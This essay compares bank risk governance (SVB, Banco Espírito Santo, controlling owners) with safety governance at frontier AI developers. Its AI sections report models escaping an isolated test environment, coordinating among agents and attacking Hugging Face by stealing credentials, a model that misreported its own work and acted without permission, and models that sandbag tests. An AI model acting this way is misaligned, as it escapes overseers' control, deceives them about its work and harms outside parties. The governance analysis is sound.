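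The examiners were slow to act on what they found. They rated SVB's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 and did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and that examiners should have closely scrutinized the risk from rising interest rates.

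Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the Fed's review, but they were still judging their employer, and they finished in less than seven weeks. They acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight. Their criticism of the Fed is more persuasive because it was unwelcome to their employer. Their criticism of SVB's directors calls for the same caution as supervisors' verdicts after 2008.

### What two failures can show

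The failures of SVB and Credit Suisse show that a bank can have a mandated risk committee and still make disastrous mistakes, but they don't show how often such committees prevent them. If a committee at another bank made managers sell long-term bonds in 2021, that bank would have had a slightly less profitable year, and there would have been no review to record the losses it avoided.

Failure is also a noisy measure of oversight. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve listed the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to their capital, and some smaller banks ranked above SVB. Only a handful of American banks failed in 2023. Some of the banks that survived may have had boards as careless as SVB's but depositors who were less likely to leave.

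Limit breaches could provide a fairer test than failures, because they also happen at banks that survive. Examiners can see when a bank exceeded a limit, how long it took to get back under it, and whether it did so by reducing the risk, raising the limit or changing the model. Researchers with access to examiners' records could compare banks whose CROs had more or less authority. But these records are confidential, and the Fed released SVB's only because the bank had collapsed.

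## Risk oversight where one owner or founder controls the bank

Some banks have a controlling owner who can choose the board. Members of the risk committee at such a bank may have no ties to its managers but still owe their seats to the person whose risks they are supposed to question. No single shareholder could choose the board at Wells Fargo, Silicon Valley Bank or Credit Suisse.

### Control by votes and influence by reputation

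An owner controls a bank by having enough votes to choose its directors. On the New York Stock Exchange, a company may count as controlled if one person, group or other company has more than 50% of those votes, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. A smaller block can still give an owner control if the other shares are spread among many shareholders and few of them vote.

An owner's share of the votes can exceed their share of profits and losses. Suppose a bank has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds another 10 million shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 10% of the bank but has 100 million of its 190 million votes, or 53%. A chain of companies can have a similar effect. A family that owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a bank, can choose the bank's directors while bearing only 26% of its losses.

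A founder with few shares can also dominate a board, because directors trust the person who built the bank. If they lose that trust, they can dismiss the founder, whereas directors who defy a controlling owner will probably lose their own seats.

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that independent directors at a company with a controlling owner have good reason to side with the owner and too little reason to resist. Reformers have tried for years to reduce chief executives' informal influence over who joins the board, but a controlling owner has much more power over that choice. The owner may also be able to offer a cooperative director a board seat at another company.

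This also weakens a chief risk officer's (CRO's) direct access to the board. A CRO who bypasses the chief executive reaches a committee that the same owner chose, and requiring directors to approve the CRO's dismissal offers little protection if they follow the owner's wishes.

One advantage controlling owners have over scattered shareholders is that they have both the power and a reason to police managers. A controlling owner with a fortune invested in Wells Fargo might have replaced Carrie Tolstedt years earlier.

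### How the rules treat owners

Under American rules, a director's independence depends mostly on their ties to managers, and a large shareholding does not by itself rule it out. Someone with 60% of the votes could therefore chair the risk committee under the text of Regulation YY in the eCFR, if they passed the tests of employment, family and business ties. Securities rules are stricter about audit committees, which generally cannot include anyone who controls the company.

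Under EBA and ESMA's *Final report on guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2021), European supervisors presume that a director is not independent if the director is a controlling shareholder, represents or works for one, or is a close relative of one. This applies even if the owner is a government. The bank can try to persuade its supervisor that the director is independent. ESMA and EBA's *Draft joint guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026) would keep this presumption. But neither version treats a director as dependent merely because the owner's votes put them on the board, which is the problem Bebchuk and Hamdani describe.

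The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines an independent director as one free of undue influence, including from owners. It says directors must serve the bank as a whole regardless of who appointed them, and suggests that where a controlling shareholder picked the board's members, the board could periodically review whether they are doing so. If the bank belongs to a group, its board should depart from any group policies that would harm the bank's sound management. These principles are sensible, but they rely on directors to enforce them against the person who appointed those directors.

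### Limits on lending to the owner

Separate rules limit what an owner can take out of a bank. In the United States, a bank's loans to any one affiliate, such as its parent or a sister company, generally cannot exceed 10% of the bank's capital, and its loans to all affiliates together cannot exceed 20%. Most such loans need collateral, and the terms must be at least as good for the bank as those it would give an unrelated borrower. Other rules prevent banks from lending to directors, executives and large shareholders on favourable terms.

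An examiner can check these limits by comparing a loan with the cap, so enforcement does not depend on a director being willing to challenge the owner. But the examiner must know who the borrower really is, and the limits do not stop an owner from pushing the bank to make risky loans to outsiders.

### Whether large owners make banks riskier

The best-known study of owners and bank risk is *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009). Its working paper (Laeven and Levine, 2008) covered almost 300 of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. In the average country, 71% of these banks had an owner with at least 10% of the votes.

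The researchers mainly measured risk with a z-score, which is the sum of a bank's average return on assets and its equity as a share of assets, divided by the volatility of that return. If a bank earns 1% on average, has equity of 9% and its return typically varies by half a percentage point, its score is 20. Its return would have to fall by 20 times its usual variation to wipe out its equity. If the return varied by two points, the score would be 5.

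Banks whose largest owner had a bigger claim on profits had lower z-scores. A claim 28 percentage points larger, a typical difference between banks, went with a z-score about a third lower. The link was roughly half as strong when the researchers compared banks only with others in the same country. It was also weaker in countries whose laws protect small shareholders well, perhaps because managers there serve shareholders' interests even without a large owner.

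The effect of regulation also depended on who owned the bank. The table shows how much risk changed, in standard deviations, with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of rule.

| National rule | Bank with no large owner | Bank whose largest owner has a 50% claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | Risk lower by 0.3 | Risk higher by 0.2 |
| Tighter limits on business other than lending | No significant change | Risk higher by 0.4 |
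| Deposit insurance | No significant change | Risk higher by 0.4 |

The result for capital seems to contradict the earlier example, in which shareholders with more to lose preferred safe loans. Laeven and Levine suggest that a bank can meet a capital rule by raising money from other investors, so its main owner need not invest more. If the rule makes the bank less profitable to own, the owner may push for riskier loans to make up the difference. Laeven and Levine did not study risk committees, but a rule that works through directors could plausibly have less effect where one owner selects them.

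The researchers urge caution about cause and effect, since risky banks may attract large owners who want to monitor them. Ownership changed too little over time to show what happened when a bank gained or lost a large owner.

In *Bank owners or bank managers*, Reint Gropp and Matthias Köhler found that owner-controlled banks earned more than manager-controlled banks before the 2008 crisis, then lost more during it and were more likely to need government help.

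There is also a good argument for expecting family owners to be more cautious. A family with most of its wealth in one bank, which it hopes to leave to its children, has more to lose than an investor with shares in hundreds of companies. Thierno Barry, Laetitia Lepetit and Amine Tarazi (2011) found that larger family stakes were associated with less risk among unlisted European banks, but found no such link among listed ones. Giuliano Iannotta and colleagues (2007) studied 181 large European banks and found that those with more concentrated ownership had better loans and a lower risk of insolvency.

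Laeven and Levine looked for this caution and did not find it. Their results held after they controlled for whether a founder or a founder's descendant sat on the board, and owners with especially large stakes seemed no more careful than the general pattern predicted. But the argument depends on how much of each owner's wealth was in the bank, which they could not tell. The owners of the unlisted banks in the 2011 study may have had much more at stake personally.

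Caprio, Laeven and Levine found in *Governance and Bank Valuation* that families or governments controlled most banks outside a few countries, and that banks were worth more when the controlling owner had a larger claim on profits. Investors therefore seem to like large owners, but a higher value to shareholders does not make a bank safer for anyone else.

### Banco Espírito Santo

The Espírito Santo family controlled Banco Espírito Santo (BES), one of Portugal's largest banks, through a chain of holding companies that held well under half of its shares. Ricardo Salgado, a family member, ran the bank for more than 20 years. The family's group also owned hotel, property and other businesses, and borrowed heavily.

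In November 2013, information from BES showed that Espírito Santo International, a company at the top of the group, had left a very large amount of debt out of its accounts, according to Portugal's central bank (Banco de Portugal, 2014). Auditors had relied on the companies' accounts and expected almost no losses on banks' loans to the group.

The central bank responded by ring-fencing BES, ordering it to limit its dealings with the rest of the group, but the ring-fence did not fully hold. Carlos Costa, the central bank's governor, told a parliamentary inquiry that there was evidence of a massive substitution of BES's debt for the group's, meant to bypass the ring-fence (Costa, in *Address to the Banco Espírito Santo and Grupo Banco Espírito Santo*). Salgado disobeyed the central bank's instructions 21 times between December 2013 and July 2014, according to a leaked audit (reported in Portugal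 Resident, *Forensic audit shows Salgado “disobeyed Bank of Portugal 21 times”*).

On 11 July 2014 the central bank said publicly that BES had enough capital to absorb losses on the family's other businesses. It based this on figures from BES and its auditor, as Banco de Portugal (2014) later acknowledged. On 30 July BES reported a loss of almost €3.6 billion for the first half of the year. The central bank suspended the executives responsible for risk, compliance and audit, and took away the votes of the family's holding company. Four days later it broke up BES, and a fund for failing banks put €4.9 billion into the part that survived.

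BES's risk staff could assess an ordinary borrower but were poorly placed to assess this one, because the debts were missing from the accounts of a company above the bank in the ownership chain, and the executive in charge of risk sat on a committee that Salgado led. A stronger CRO could have refused to accept the group's figures without proof, but would have needed the supervisor's backing to enforce that refusal. Lusa (2024) reported that the main criminal case did not reach court until October 2024.

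### Metro Bank and First Republic

Vernon Hill, an American banker, founded Metro Bank in London in 2010 and chaired it while holding only a few per cent of its shares. Metro paid his wife's architecture firm to design its branches, an arrangement some shareholders disliked. In January 2019 the bank revealed that it had treated some loans as safer than they were, which made its capital look larger relative to its risks than it was. Its share price fell by more than a third in a day.

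The PRA fined Metro £5.4 million for failings that lasted from May 2016 to January 2019 (*Final Notice*, 2021). The Financial Conduct Authority separately found that in October 2018 the chief executive and the finance chief published a figure the bank knew was wrong, without making sure that the audit committee and the board considered whether to include it (FCA, 2022). The directors could not challenge the decision because nobody had put it to them. These findings concern the executives and don't show that Hill's standing caused the error.

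Hill left the board at the end of 2019 under pressure from shareholders, who could not have forced out a majority owner.

Jim Herbert founded First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, in 1985. He was chief executive until 2022 and executive chairman when it failed in May 2023, although he owned only a small share. First Republic had made large mortgages at low fixed rates and relied heavily on uninsured deposits, so it was exposed to rising interest rates and a run in much the same way as Silicon Valley Bank.

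First Republic had no holding company, so Regulation YY did not apply to it, but it still had a risk committee and a CRO. Risk staff could measure how much the bank would lose if rates rose, but substantially reducing that potential loss would have required them to question the cheap mortgages that had attracted its customers for decades. The public record does not establish that Herbert overruled them, and a bank with no founder in charge had failed in a similar way two months earlier.

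### First Citizens

First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought most of Silicon Valley Bank from the FDIC in March 2023. The Holding family has led First Citizens for three generations and holds many of its Class B shares, which carry 16 votes each. Frank Holding Jr. is both chairman and chief executive. First Citizens has bought more than 20 failed banks since 2009, usually on terms that limited its risk.

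This record fits the argument that families with much of their wealth in a bank are careful with it. It is less informative about the risk function. Regulation YY requires First Citizens to have a risk committee and a CRO, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have restrained the family or simply agreed with it. The family's votes would also protect a reckless future head of the family.

### Ways to restrain a controlling owner

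Several of the remedies are meant to make directors less dependent on the owner, and the simplest is to require more independent directors. Under European guidelines, independent directors should make sure that no individual or small group dominates decisions. Under the Basel principles, a majority of the risk committee should be independent. An independent majority helps when the owner is merely overconfident, since more people will ask questions, but it helps less against a determined owner, who can replace those directors.

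Bebchuk and Hamdani would therefore give other shareholders at least a veto over the appointment, re-election or removal of some directors. Deals in which the owner's interests conflict with everyone else's would need these directors' approval. Britain, Italy and Israel have adopted versions of the idea. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) develop it further and also consider requiring approval by a majority of the other shareholders.

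At BES, such directors would have had a strong reason to oppose lending to the family's companies, because the other shareholders stood to lose from it. They would be much less useful against the risky loans in the earlier example, which every shareholder would want. The proposal also deliberately leaves business strategy to the owner, and a bank's strategy may be its main risk.

Ring-fencing and lending limits protect the bank's money without changing who runs it. The ring-fence at Banco Espírito Santo failed partly because the central bank left the family's chief executive in charge of carrying it out.

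Supervisors can also act against the owner directly. EU law lets them suspend the votes of a large shareholder whose influence is likely to harm a bank's sound management, and American regulators can ban an individual controlling shareholder from banking for serious misconduct. No risk committee can limit an owner's control in this way. But at BES, the central bank suspended the family's votes about eight months after it learned of the hidden debts, and by then BES had already incurred the losses.

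## What frontier AI developers have now and what they are asked to have

Frontier AI developers each have different parts of the bank structure. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a board committee that can stop a model release. Anthropic made a senior officer responsible for its safety policy. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, rely on board committees that deal with risk in general. No American law requires any of them to have a board risk committee or a chief risk officer for AI.

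The dates in this table are when each company announced or described an arrangement, and some of these arrangements may have changed since. For companies other than OpenAI, the safety entries come mainly from the safety policies they published in 2024 and 2025.

| | Board committee | Who leads safety | Who can stop a release | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (May 2024) | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems (September 2026) | The committee (October 2025) | The nonprofit appoints and can remove directors (October 2025) |
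| Anthropic | None named in its safety policy (2025) | Jared Kaplan, responsible scaling officer and chief science officer (October 2024) | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025) | A trust with no financial stake can elect most directors (2025) |
| Google | Alphabet agreed to create a risk and compliance committee (2025) | Shane Legg led Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (2025) | Internal councils review models near danger thresholds (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half (2025) |
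| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee (2025) | No single head named in its framework (2025) | Senior managers (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% (2025) |
| SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI | None named in xAI's framework (2025) | Planned a "risk owner" for each main danger (2025) | No separate body named (2025) | Elon Musk holds a majority (2026) |

At three of the five developers, founders can outvote everyone else, so the directors are in the same position as directors of a bank with a controlling owner.

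Reporting lines are harder to establish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security, compliance and legal affairs among the officers who can propose changes to it. It does not mention a chief risk officer, specify whom the head of safety systems reports to, or give that person a right to meet directors without the chief executive.

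### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees major releases and can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The concessions include these:

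- When the company's directors decide matters of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can make the company reduce a risk, including by halting a release.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and its board must have an Audit & Risk committee made up of independent directors.
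- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

The first concession goes further than anything in Regulation YY, because it bars directors from considering shareholders' gains when they decide a safety question. Wishnick wants the Federal Reserve to give bank committees a similar purpose. But OpenAI has not publicly said which decisions count as matters of safety and security. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so stopping an important release could reduce its money for charitable work.

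Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is stronger evidence of a committee using its power than outsiders have for most banks, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

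The committee's independence is less certain. In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The concessions required a second director to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's by late October. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members work part-time.

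OpenAI has since added expertise in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make this risk acceptable. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment would meet the requirement for a second separate director.

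*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both boards in July. Vince was once the chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs and now runs a bank that must follow Regulation YY, so he has the experience that rule requires. However, both men's companies are OpenAI customers featured on its website, and Not For Private Gain considers this a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI's board decides for itself whether a director with such a tie counts as independent.

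### A danger that arose before release

A committee that decides on releases may act too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

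On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later. Its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI realized its own models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

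It is unclear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems and, if someone did, why the tests continued. If nobody did, the committee was in a similar position to JPMorgan's risk committee before the London loss. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

OpenAI then added controls at earlier stages. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security and monitoring. OpenAI also paused some training, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), models of the Astra class must now pass alignment tests, which measure how reliably they do what people intend, before OpenAI's own staff can use them.

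OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a further control on frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer would have to document why any such run is safe before continuing it. Several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run. They would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Research managers would answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

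This would give the head of safety the kind of veto that some banks give a CRO. But the guidelines are early, and OpenAI has begun to carry them out and expects to revise them. A veto also protects little if the chief executive can replace someone who uses it, and the published guidelines have no clear equivalent of the Basel principle that directors should approve a CRO's removal.

The people in these jobs have been changing. Days before the attack on Hugging Face, the previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

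### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, The Wall Street Journal reported (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

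Jain told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

Outsiders do not know who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it. Kolter's committee has the final say on releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), but there is no public record of it voting on this model. Managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee had to consider it, perhaps because they expected a refusal. In that case, the committee would have influenced the outcome without taking any publicly visible action.

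Whoever made the decision, a warning from staff changed a commercial plan, which did not happen at MF Global. But changing the plan was not especially costly, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Refusing to release a model that had no close substitute, while a rival was about to release its own, would be a harder test.

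### The European code of practice

The most detailed requirements for AI companies' risk governance are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these requirements, and Meta refused to sign.

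Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, which here means large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company is presumed to have done this properly if it follows the code's suggested arrangement, which closely resembles a bank's.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it under the suggested arrangement | Closest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
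| Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another independent body | Board risk committee |
| Ownership of the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | First line: traders and lenders |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a CRO, who does not run research or products | Second line: CRO and risk unit |
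| Assurance that the measures are adequate | For example, a head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate | Third line: internal audit |

The code therefore mentions both a risk committee and a CRO, but only as examples. It requires companies to give these people adequate resources. EU banking rules require directors to approve the dismissal of a bank's head of risk, but the code has no such rule for the executive who monitors risk.

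OpenAI's framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. US rules similarly require a large foreign bank to set up a US risk committee. However, a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, and engineers in California will make most of the important decisions. The published framework does not specify which officers hold the other three responsibilities.

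Anthropic chose Kaplan, its chief science officer, to be responsible for its safety policy, so he may have to judge risks that come from his own research. The suggested arrangement would separate those jobs, at least for the executive who monitors risk.

### American laws and agreements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company can choose those practices. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

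This gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework that goes beyond its legal duties. Not For Private Gain notes that some commitments appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of certain capabilities. Breaking one of these commitments would not violate SB 53 in the same way.

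SB 53 may help risk staff more through its whistleblower rules. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee in Paul Moore's position could thus reach the board without relying on the chief executive.

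New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it broadly follows California's approach and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The department already supervises the state's banks and insurers, but the act does not extend the governance rules for those firms to AI companies.

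The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and its effect will depend largely on those standards. An auditor who reports to directors and checks whether managers heed the safety team could add much more than one who reports to managers and checks only whether the team exists.

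Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Their main provisions would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government evaluate and block dangerous models. Transformer does not list a mandatory risk officer or board risk committee among the main provisions. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to bank supervision than to a rule about boards.

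### Proposals borrowed from finance

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed applying the three lines to AI companies. Research and product teams would manage the risks they create. Specialists, who might work under a CRO, would advise and check those teams, and internal auditors would report to the board on both groups. He argued that this would expose risks that nobody was covering and give directors information that had not passed through managers.

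In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues. Under the framework, companies would decide how much risk they will tolerate, ideally as a probability of a given harm, and translate this into measurable triggers. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of hacking skill, the company would have to bring its security up to a matching level before continuing work. Risk owners, a risk officer who can challenge them, auditors and a board committee would share responsibility for enforcing this.

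A stated risk tolerance would serve the same purpose as a bank's risk appetite. OpenAI's framework defines tiers by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It does not give a probability of disaster that the company would accept. Bank limits are easier to set because a bank has decades of data on loan losses, while an AI developer must estimate the chance of events that have never happened. Still, without a number, directors cannot easily tell whether managers have become more willing to take risks from one model to the next.

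The most practical of these proposals concerns the third line, internal audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone checks these companies' governance and controls as a whole. Outside evaluators mostly test particular models for particular dangers. The researchers distinguish three things that auditors could examine.

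| Subject of the audit | Example | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves? | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Do monitoring and access controls work in practice? | More slowly |
| Governance | Can someone override the decision to hold back a release? | Slowest |

An audit of OpenAI's systems before July might have found that its monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An audit of the model alone could have missed this because the monitors were not part of it.

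Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss two or three releases between visits. They therefore suggest checking different subjects at different intervals. They also favour a team with a chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists who see only what they need. This would reduce the risk of leaking a model or the details of how it works, though auditors who cannot see sensitive material may miss the most serious weaknesses. Schuett, whose later work they discuss, warns that auditors may also struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

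In July 2025, SaferAI scored companies' risk management against similar criteria, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Governance was only one part of each score, and the ratings predate OpenAI's restructuring and most of the requirements described here. They also rely on what companies publish, so a company could raise its score by writing a better policy without giving its risk staff more power.

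## Whether the bank model could work for AI developers

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have already promised to copy part of the bank structure. The White House accord calls for internal safety teams, outside auditors and an independent committee of directors that receives reports from both groups and from the staff who run the safety controls, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies aim to have such a committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

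The case for making AI developers adopt the full structure rests on six premises:

1. AI developers, like banks, can impose losses on outsiders that their owners do not bear.
2. People can measure the risks well enough to set limits and notice when a company breaches them.
3. Enough qualified people are independent of the companies.
4. A supervisor with access to information and the power to impose sanctions stands behind the structure.
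5. Controlling owners and founders cannot simply override it.
6. The structure restrained executives at banks.

### Who bears the losses

An AI developer has no insured depositors, but its investors may still have too little reason to be careful, because they can lose no more than they have invested and a model could do far more damage than that. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that if a terrorist used a model to develop a biological weapon, the harm would fall on society rather than on the developer.

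Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can release a model that would add $10 billion to its value but has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The owners have a 99% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, so releasing the model gains them $8.9 billion on average. Even if the company paid its victims everything it had, outsiders would lose $19 billion on average. In the earlier bank example, shareholders preferred safety once they had 20 at stake instead of 5. This developer would have to be worth about $990 billion before its owners had a financial reason to hold the model back.

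The example leaves out the benefits to customers. If customers would gain more than about $10 billion on average, the release would be worth its risk, and a committee told to consider only safety would be wrong to stop it. That is a good reason to let the committee consider benefits to the public, but not to leave the decision to the owners.

### Measuring the risk

Banks and nuclear plants have widely accepted measures of risk, such as how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage. There is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model, as the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges. Some models can also recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it.

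*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Pranav Mehta, 2026) suggests a formula for how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the computing power used to train the model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect. A model trained with 100 units of computing power, with 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, would score 40.

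A company could lower its score to 16 without changing the model by revising its estimate of the model's reach to 0.2. Silicon Valley Bank similarly got back under its limit by assuming that depositors would stay longer. Mehta expects this kind of revision and borrows a remedy from the Basel rules, which stop a bank's own models from cutting its measured risk below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. With the same floor, the company could not report a score below 29.

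A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a model sealed inside a test environment would score close to zero because it has almost no reach. Yet the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be in an isolated environment. Mehta would set a small minimum for the reach of very capable models, but with a minimum of 0.05 the example model would still score only 4.

However, a company can set limits on staff conduct without having to measure danger. For example, it can forbid staff to test a frontier model without monitoring the model's written reasoning, or to continue a test after unexplained suspicious activity. Anyone with access to the company's records can tell whether staff obeyed. OpenAI would have broken both rules in July. A risk committee could enforce these limits now, whereas a limit on total risk would be largely guesswork.

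### Finding independent experts

Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Business ties are also hard to avoid, because AI developers sell to so many other companies, including those run by two of OpenAI's directors.

The shortage is less serious for directors than for technical staff. Regulation YY requires only one expert on each committee, and the essay on continuous supervision counts three to six American companies at the frontier. Mark Thomas thinks the people who govern an AI regulator need judgment and a willingness to confront companies more than scientific distinction. The same is probably true of risk committees. Gomez and colleagues note that examining a model takes scarce specialists, but auditors can mostly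 use established methods to examine how a company makes decisions.

A supervisor would need more specialists. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest banking groups. Matching that at six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people and cost up to $120 million a year if each earned $1 million. The companies could easily pay this through fees, but Congress does not normally let civil servants earn $1 million.

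### A supervisor behind the committee

No American agency has the continuing powers over AI developers that the Federal Reserve has over banks. The White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents.

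The government has still stopped a model. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released Fable 5 and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and officials later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Officials who intervene this way have no regular way to learn about a danger before release, and companies cannot predict what will lead them to act.

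Any of the three main bills before Congress could supply some of the missing powers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

But a supervisor may fail to use its powers. In spring 2023 regulators closed First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, all of which examiners had been supervising. They were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history, before adjusting for inflation. Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) starts from these failures.

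An AI supervisor might also face political pressure. Officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Thomas says the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so formal independence would do little to protect the supervisor. It might scrutinise developers too little or too much, depending on whether the president favours them.

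### Founders who control the votes

Founders control the votes at Google, Meta and SpaceX, so a compulsory risk committee there would consist of people the founders were willing to accept. An independent committee is more plausible at OpenAI and Anthropic, where founders do not control the votes.

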